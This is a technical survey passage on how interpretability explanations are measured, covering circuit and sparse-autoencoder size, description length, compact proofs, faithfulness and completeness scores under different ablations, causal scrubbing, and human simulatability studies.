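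The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a part. Gao and colleagues use very small parts. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single number, and an edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one number and writes another counts as three nodes and two edges. Other researchers count a whole attention head as one node, so their 12-node circuits may contain far more components than Gao's 12-node circuit for closing strings. Gao and colleagues also note that circuits built from SAE latents by Samuel Marks and colleagues had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Those circuits describe ordinary models, while Gao's come from models trained to have few nonzero weights, so the difference in size could come from the models as well as the choice of parts.

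Circuits also get bigger when they have to perform better. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on a task at 0.15. Their search was imperfect, so they removed some leftover nodes by hand. In the circuit for nested lists, they also merged nodes that looked redundant, though they warn that merging can hide superposition.

The count also leaves out what the same components do elsewhere. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The drawing of the nested-list circuit has four edges, but the circuit's channels have 283, and parts that the drawing leaves out have another 1,217. One of the circuit's nodes takes three meaningful values (outside a list, in a list and in a nested list), but it counts as one node, the same as a node that is only on or off.

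### Description length

Counting bits puts the number of parts, the size of the dictionary and the strengths on one scale. The minimum description length (MDL) principle says that among explanations that are equally accurate, one should prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For every token, the message has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits per strength, they bound the cost by

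$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This corresponds to listing the active latents one by one. A list has an order, which the friend doesn't need. Dropping the order gives the exact cost of naming one set of latents out of all possible sets of that size, a formula that Fel and colleagues use for blocks:

$$\log_2\binom{D}{L_0} + B\,L_0.$$

Here are three hypothetical SAEs with the same reconstruction error and 8 bits per strength:

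| | Width 16,384, L0 of 50 | Width 65,536, L0 of 40 | Width 65,536, L0 of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active (bits) | 486 | 481 | 534 |
| Their strengths (bits) | 400 | 320 | 360 |
| Total per token (bits) | 886 | 801 | 894 |
| Upper bound (bits) | 1,100 | 960 | 1,080 |

The second SAE has a shorter description than the first almost entirely because it has ten fewer strengths to send. Naming 40 latents out of 65,536 takes about as many bits as naming 50 out of 16,384. The third SAE has a lower L0 than the first but a longer description, so the two measures rank them differently. The upper bound also ranks these two incorrectly, so it is fine for rough estimates but not for close comparisons.

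The exact formula still treats every set of latents as equally likely. If some latents are active far more often than others, a code that gives the frequent ones shorter names uses fewer bits on average. For real SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore use the entropy of each latent's activations, which is the average number of bits the best such code needs.

They illustrate the bound with an SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per strength, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activations. They give 13,993 bits for a lookup table with an entry for every possible 128-token text, but they get this figure by multiplying the two terms in the brackets. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE's description is still shorter, but by much less. The SAE also reproduces only 93 percent of the variance,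 while the other two descriptions are exact.

A better test of the idea used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths to the same error. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these two in sparsity, and had latents for pen strokes that can appear in several digits. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one simple dataset and the researchers' own reading of sample latents.

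Description length also suggests when a dictionary should split a concept. Suppose 10 percent of texts are in French and 10 percent are recipes. A dictionary can have one latent for French and one for recipes, or three latents that are never active together: French recipes, other French texts and other recipes. The three latents always have a lower L0. If language and topic are independent, the two latents take 0.938 bits per text and the three take 0.954, so the two latents give the shorter description. If 8 percent of all texts are French recipes, the three latents take 0.685 bits and give the shorter description.

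Grouping latents changes the number of bits as well as the count. If the first SAE's 16,384 latents came in 8,192 pairs that always fired together, naming 25 pairs would take 241 bits instead of 486, and the total would drop to 641. Fel and colleagues tested grouping on DINOv3, an image model. Blocks of directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at equal accuracy, and in one of three designs the best size was two to four directions per block. Another design did best with one to three, and description length changed little near the best sizes, so they are more confident that grouping helps than in any particular block size.

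### The cost of the dictionary and its names

So far the friend has received the dictionary for free. In a layer with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, 8 bits per number makes the dictionary of 16,384 directions cost about 101 million bits and the one of 65,536 about 403 million. One pays this once, so the total per token over $N$ tokens is

$$\log_2\binom{D}{L_0} + B\,L_0 + \frac{8 \cdot 768 \cdot D}{N}.$$

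For one million tokens, the narrow SAE needs 986 bits per token and the wide one with an L0 of 40 needs 1,203, which reverses the ranking. For 100 million tokens, they need 887 and 805. The two are equal at about 3.6 million tokens. SAE training sets are usually much larger than that, so the dictionary rarely matters when $N$ is the size of the training set, but it can matter for someone explaining behavior on one small task. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a similar penalty to training, based on each entry's largest coefficient across the data, so an entry that no input uses adds nothing to the penalty.

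The comparison also assumed equal reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues add the bits needed to correct any error above a chosen tolerance. If the error is spread evenly over 768 dimensions and exceeds the tolerance in all of them, a 17 percent increase in error adds about 85 bits per token, which would cancel the wide SAE's advantage.

A person also needs descriptions of the latents. If each description has 15 words at 10 bits per word, it takes 150 bits. Describing every latent takes 2.5 million bits for the narrow dictionary and 9.8 million for the wide one, whose shorter code makes up the difference after about 87,000 tokens. To understand a single token, though, a person needs only 50 descriptions with the narrow dictionary (7,500 bits) or 40 with the wide one (6,000 bits). The wide dictionary is again more compact, though for this reader the descriptions take several times more bits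 than the code itself.

For a passage of a few hundred tokens, the answer depends on how often the same latents recur and whether 15 words are enough to describe each one. If a dictionary has dozens of latents for the letter "P", each description has to specify the context its latent covers, and the shared labels McCann found show that real descriptions often don't.

### Compact proofs

Another approach measures how much computation an explanation saves. Running a model on every possible input establishes its accuracy for certain, but someone who understands the model should need less computation to prove that it is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights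 and an argument that the result can never exceed the model's real accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A proof is tight if the accuracy it guarantees is close to the real accuracy.

The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy what they attend to. Because of this structure, a model that is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on mixtures of them, so a proof can skip most of the 16.8 million inputs. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of how many numbers are possible at each position. Proofs whose computation grows more slowly also treat all numbers well below the maximum alike and assume the worst case among them.

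Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. The last column below shows their measure of missing understanding, the number of free parameters left to fill in after accepting the proof's assumptions about structure.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 | $2^{14}$ |
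| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5 | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports using length to measure understanding. The relationship is weaker among the shortest proofs, where simplifying the attention calculation halves the number of unexplained dimensions but makes the proof longer and slightly weaker.

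Tightness depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs treat attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention fit this description better. Tightness also depends on the proof writer's technique. Separating each quantity's average from its variation before assuming the worst about both raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent without noticeably changing the proof's length.

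The main obstacle is noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, each error was small. But without knowing how the errors combine, a proof has to assume the worst case. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made it useless even though the explanation was nearly right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound is not strong evidence against it. Failed proofs still helped in that work by showing that the researchers' understanding of some networks was incomplete.

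*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same standard to MLPs. Checking an MLP on all $n$ inputs takes time proportional to $n$ times its parameter count, and the paper treats this brute-force check as showing zero understanding. It aims for a bound that can be computed in time proportional to the parameter count plus $n$.

These proofs were written by hand for tiny models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such a proof from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE whose latents reconstruct many layers at once. The proof keeps only the strongest latent at each neuron and treats the others as error. This error is large in standard crosscoders, where the strongest latent supplies about 30 percent of the total on average. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but uninformative for the whole model.

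### Short descriptions that are hard to read

The 886-bit code is hard to read. Listing 50 latents by number takes 700 bits. The exact formula reduces this to 486 by replacing the list with one very large number that identifies the set among all possible sets. The last 214 bits of compression make the explanation worse for a person, who would need a computer to recover the latents from that number.

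Small networks provide stronger evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest network takes 11,264 bits, about as many as the first SAE's code uses for 13 tokens. *AlgZoo* discusses three networks in detail and reports a full understanding of the smallest but not the largest. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes the target of calculating a model's loss from its weights, without running samples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. This target doesn't reward small size as such and, unlike a compact proof, doesn't require assuming the worst about noise.

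A long description can also be easy to read. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 make a long list, but each entry has a plain name, such as "curve facing up and to the left". The single block that replaces them is more compact, but to read it, Fel and colleagues had to choose axes, because training produces arbitrary ones, and then split the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. They argue that the list is an artifact of the SAE and that the block is closer to what the network represents. This argument is about faithfulness and could be right even if most people find the list easier to read.

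The length of an explanation matters less when a reader can understand each part separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, under which the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of their separate explanations. If 50 latents meet this requirement, a reader has 50 things to learn. If every pair can interact, the reader also has to check 1,225 pairs, although L0 is 50 in both cases.

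In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also define a good explanation as a short one that stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. Without that minimum, "a mathematical function" would be an excellent description of any component. They accept that the length of an explanation in human terms depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. The curve block may be the shorter explanation for someone who knows Fourier analysis, but anyone else has to learn it first.

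## Measuring faithfulness

A compact explanation of a model can still be false, so researchers also test whether it is faithful. They apply up to three criteria, which one example can illustrate. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

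The weakest requirement for faithfulness is that an explanation match the model's outputs. A wrong explanation can meet it if the test sentences are too similar. For example, if every sentence names the recipient first, the rule "repeat the first name" matches the outputs as well as the real explanation does.

A stricter standard requires an explanation to correctly predict how the model's outputs change when someone alters its activations. If Wang and colleagues are right, the model should still favor "Mary" when they switch off every head outside the circuit.

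Mechanistic faithfulness is the strictest standard, requiring an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps. For example, Wang and colleagues claim that the heads that detect repetition pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. They tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88 percent as much as disrupting the next group of heads did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

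### Plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation's power to convince its plausibility, and argue that researchers often confuse it with faithfulness. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce convincing text, but nothing ties that text to the classifier's computation. As an example of the harm this can do, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

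Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need one. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

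Faithfulness and plausibility could still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of language models' explanations, and found that the ratings rose with a faithfulness score based on interventions. But the sample was small, and larger models wrote better explanations, so model size may account for some of the correlation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of whoever gives the explanation, not a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

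Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be measured by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find an input on which it fails, and a yes-or-no test would reject all explanations.

### Scoring a circuit

For circuits, the usual graded score comes from ablating everything outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

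$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is some measure of performance, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model picks the right one of two answers 95 percent of the time, the circuit 90 percent, and the fully ablated model 50 percent, which is guessing. The score is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(0.95 - 0.50) \approx 0.89$. Simply dividing the circuit's accuracy by the model's would give 0.95, but it would also give 0.53 to a circuit that only guesses.

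Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. They did not subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference as a baseline, which makes no difference if that model favors neither name.

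The faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this happens when the neurons outside the circuit mostly suppress the answer, so removing them makes the model more confident. A circuit that scores 1.2 is therefore no closer to the model than one that scores 0.8.

A circuit can also score well while leaving out much of what the model uses. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. If a model has two mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one can get a perfect score. Researchers therefore also measure completeness, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. Arora and colleagues use the same formula with the rest of the model in place of $C$, and the ideal score is 0. If the model in the example still gets 60 percent right without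 the circuit, the score is $0.10/0.45 \approx 0.22$.

*Sparse Transformer* tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. Faithfulness was at least 0.95 for 14 of them, but ablating the circuit reduced the probability of the model's answer to a fifth or less for only 11.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter version of completeness. If one removes any part $K$ of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, the two should still perform alike:

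$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. There are far too many choices of $K$ to try them all. Random choices and whole groups of heads produced only small differences. But a search that built up $K$ step by step to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's entire logit difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) avoids sampling by removing only the whole circuit, which is much cheaper but tests a single choice of $K$.

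Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but removing even the easier choices of $K$ (random parts or whole groups) showed that it was incomplete.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each node, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit such that, once $K$ is removed, removing the node too noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Removing $K$ first matters because a backup head may do nothing until the main heads are gone. Every head in the circuit met this requirement, though removing some of them changed performance by only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

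Another check compares a circuit with random sets of edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of the same size. This test is easy to pass, because a random set of edges rarely forms a working path from input to output.

### The choice of ablation

All of these scores depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any constant that later layers rely on. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over some set of inputs, so it removes only what varies between them. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another input, which also preserves whatever is constant and keeps the values realistic. Researchers also choose between ablating a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, and ablating an edge, which changes this for only one later component.

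In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the name circuit using different ablation methods. The original 87 percent came from mean ablation of nodes at specific positions in the sentence. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and tended to fall when they used resampling instead of means or ablated at every position. Some combinations scored above 100 percent, and others scored below 0, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name. Ablating specific edges at specific positions, which best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100 percent.

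The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 80 percent, but the average of the two ratios (50 and 200 percent) is 125 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so errors in opposite directions can still produce a good average.

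The test sentences affect the score too. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") than for those that name the recipient first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2. A circuit found on recipient-first sentences had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on giver-first ones.

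The ablation method can change even the baseline. In another task, where a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation of the whole model leaves an accuracy of about 33 percent, as expected from guessing. Resampling leaves 0 percent, because the new activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

Some of these disagreements are about what the task is. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, which compiles a known program into a tiny transformer. One program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one edge in its transformer carries only the position of each character. The edge is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which preserves them because they are the same for every input. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such programs because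 the "true" circuits were based on zero ablation, while the algorithms used or approximated resampling. All three could recover the circuits perfectly when judged against the edges that resampling requires. Likewise, someone who wants the name circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all should use zero ablation, while someone who takes that for granted should use mean ablation.

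Resampling can be lenient or strict, depending on which inputs the new activations come from. In one task, Gao and colleagues use pairs of programs that differ only in whether a variable holds a set or a string. Because both programs use the same variable name, swapping activations between them never disturbs the components that copy the name, so a circuit can omit those components without lowering its score. Such swaps gave good scores but unsatisfying circuits. Gao and colleagues instead replaced activations with averages over their training text, which made the circuits much more complete. Resampling from all of that text would be stricter still, and was much harder to satisfy in early tests.

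### Causal scrubbing and adversarial ablation

The circuit scores test a list of parts, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) has researchers write their explanation as a graph and match its nodes to parts of the model. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, and the test swaps them.

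Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher claims that part A checks whether the first is over 3, part B checks the second, and part D checks whether either is over 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is over 3 in both. Anything supposedly irrelevant, such as the third number, can come from any input. The test works backward from the output and makes such swaps at every step. If the explanation is right, the model's loss should barely change. The score is

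$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

Chan and colleagues tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The first claim scored 88 percent together with the second and 84 percent together with the third, but all three together scored 72 percent. A more detailed explanation implies more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. The explanation that the whole model is relevant would score 100 percent, so scores are hard to compare between explanations that differ in detail. Chan and colleagues also studied induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in a text. A simple account of these heads scored 35 percent, and allowing information to flow along more paths raised the score to 86 percent.

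A false explanation can pass causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2. The false explanation is that the last number, which is always 1 or −1, doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time the sum falls by 2, which cancels the error, and a quarter of the time it rises by 2, which makes the error 4. The average error is still 2, so the explanation scores 100 percent. Checking individual inputs would reveal the problem. The test also cannot distinguish two methods that give the same result, such as two sorting algorithms, unless the explanation breaks them into smaller steps.

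Ordinary ablation has a similar weakness. If two components outside a circuit contribute +3 and −3 to the answer, ablating both changes nothing, and the circuit seems faithful without them. Stochastic ablation removes random subsets of the outside components, so it often removes only one of the two and exposes the omission. Adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging subset, much as Wang and colleagues did when they searched for $K$. If the search can choose a different subset for each input, it can make even a good circuit fail by exploiting random noise, so it makes sense to require the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

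Critics often say that causal scrubbing is too strict. The parentheses test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so an explanation that is nearly right at each step can do badly overall. The method also handles continuous quantities poorly, because it only swaps activations between inputs that match exactly on the claimed property. A researcher can claim an exact value, which leaves few swaps to test, or group similar values and lose performance because of the grouping. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

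One reply, in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, is that an explanation predicts the swaps will be harmless, so it is unlikely to be true if they do harm. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*, later wrote that the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. These results led his team to abandon interpretability work a few months later. The reply seems right that such an explanation is false as stated, but a slightly false explanation can still be useful. A low score is therefore a reason to look for what is missing before discarding the explanation.

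Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some support for treating faithfulness as one quantity. They describe circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and SAEs in a single mathematical language, which includes a graded notion of faithfulness. But researchers who use this language can still choose different ablations and test inputs, and so get different scores.

### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

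For an SAE, the simplest score is the reconstruction error between the activations $x$ and the SAE's output $\hat{x}$, often as a share of the total variation around the average $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

Dictionary A reproduced 78.1 percent of the variation in its layer, so its error is 21.9 percent. This measure counts errors in all directions equally, but a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more damage than a large error elsewhere.

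Loss recovered measures the damage directly. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model and calculate

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the SAE and 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers $6.7/7.0 \approx 96$ percent of the loss increase caused by zeroing. If the baseline instead replaces the activations with their average, and this gives a loss of 6.0, the same SAE recovers $2.7/3.0 = 90$ percent. The SAE's extra loss of 0.3 is the same in both cases, so it is worth reporting too.

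Circuits made of SAE latents inherit the SAE's reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of including this error as a node in the circuit if it influences the answer enough, so part of the circuit's score can come from something nobody has explained. Circuits made of neurons don't have this problem. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

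Neither SAE score measures whether the latents are the units the model computes with. A layer's raw neurons reproduce all of the variation and recover all of the loss, and so does any rotation of them, even if the resulting directions are meaningless. A transcoder carries a further risk because it replaces a computation. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that it can match a layer's outputs on ordinary data with a different mechanism, which may behave differently on unusual data.

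## Measuring whether people can predict the model

A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to the person reading it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which describe exactly what the model computes, though nobody can predict its answers by reading them. Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps people make such predictions. A person reads the explanation, then predicts the model's output on a new or altered input. The score is the person's accuracy minus the accuracy without the explanation. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

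### How the test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in two forms. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it. In another version of the counterfactual task, used in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people edit the input themselves and succeed if the model's output changes.

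Some explanations reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME, a common method that fits a simple formula to a network's behavior around one input, displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of the test input can read off the output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only inputs that they did not test in the forward test, and only the original input in the counterfactual test. They also required people to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that applied to only a few easy inputs could look good.

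As another control, they used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and gives the correct answer scores 90 percent, but only 50 percent on a balanced yes-or-no test.

Sometimes researchers want to score an explanation on the very input it explains. For this case, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, first check whether a simulator can name the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it can, the explanation leaks. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

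$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac12\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}).$$

Suppose 900 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80 to 100 percent, while 100 do not leak it and lower accuracy from 70 to 60 percent. The plain gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is $(20 - 10)/2 = 5$. In one of the paper's experiments on sentence pairs, the simulator was right 93.7 percent of the time with the explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead it. The correction is partial because half the score still comes from explanations that give the answer away.

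Researchers also disagree about how to compare gains that start from different baselines. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) instead divides accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. If one explanation raises accuracy from 50 to 60 percent and another from 80 to 88, the formula of Mayne and colleagues gives 20 and 40 percent, so the second explanation looks better. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.1, so the first does.

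### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each input by a fixed number and added the results. Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only its output. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. On ordinary apartments, the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same price to the nearest \$100,000, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

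In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. But the people who predicted the model best did not follow it more closely on the ten ordinary apartments, although following it would have improved their estimates on average.

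The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds \$350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted a price that was much too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not.

Predicting the model well may have contributed to the problem, because people who did so had just written down a price that was too high. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's price. In that experiment, warning people that the apartment was unusual removed the difference between the groups, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The effect also appeared in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels, but not in the third, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model.

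Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe interpretability as an underlying property that affects several measurable outcomes, but in their experiments those outcomes did not improve together. The participants were laypeople using one very simple model, and experts might use its formula better.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One task was to predict whether a network would label a film review positive or negative, and another was to predict whether it would classify someone as earning over \$50,000. Besides LIME, the explanations included Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction nearly always holds, and Decision Boundary, which lists edits that would flip the prediction. Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its closest stored example and displays that example. Composite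 combines the other four. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

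Only LIME on income and Prototype on the counterfactual test reached statistical significance. With 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped, so this is weak evidence for either method. The results are also weak evidence against the other methods, because most estimates are uncertain by 8 to 12 points in each direction. In the forward test, participants got a second look at the examples, which could have helped them even without an explanation.

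Participants rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not predict whether they would correctly predict the model's output. Explanations from the Composite method were among the highest rated but did not clearly help participants predict the model.

Language models' explanations of their own answers have a similar problem. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent (about 15 more right answers in 700). Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers changed a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

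Sometimes a reader correctly infers an answer from the model's explanation, but the model gives a different one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Chen and colleagues count only questions whose answer follows from the explanation, and GPT-4 gave the expected answer to about 80 percent of them. This rate was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

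### Predicting where a latent activates

Researchers can also ask people to predict how a single unit behaves. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use on images alone or on images with text.

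Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps of where it activates, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the latent to activate on a new image. If $p$ is the share of pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the share with activation below the image's average, the click scores

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-p}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

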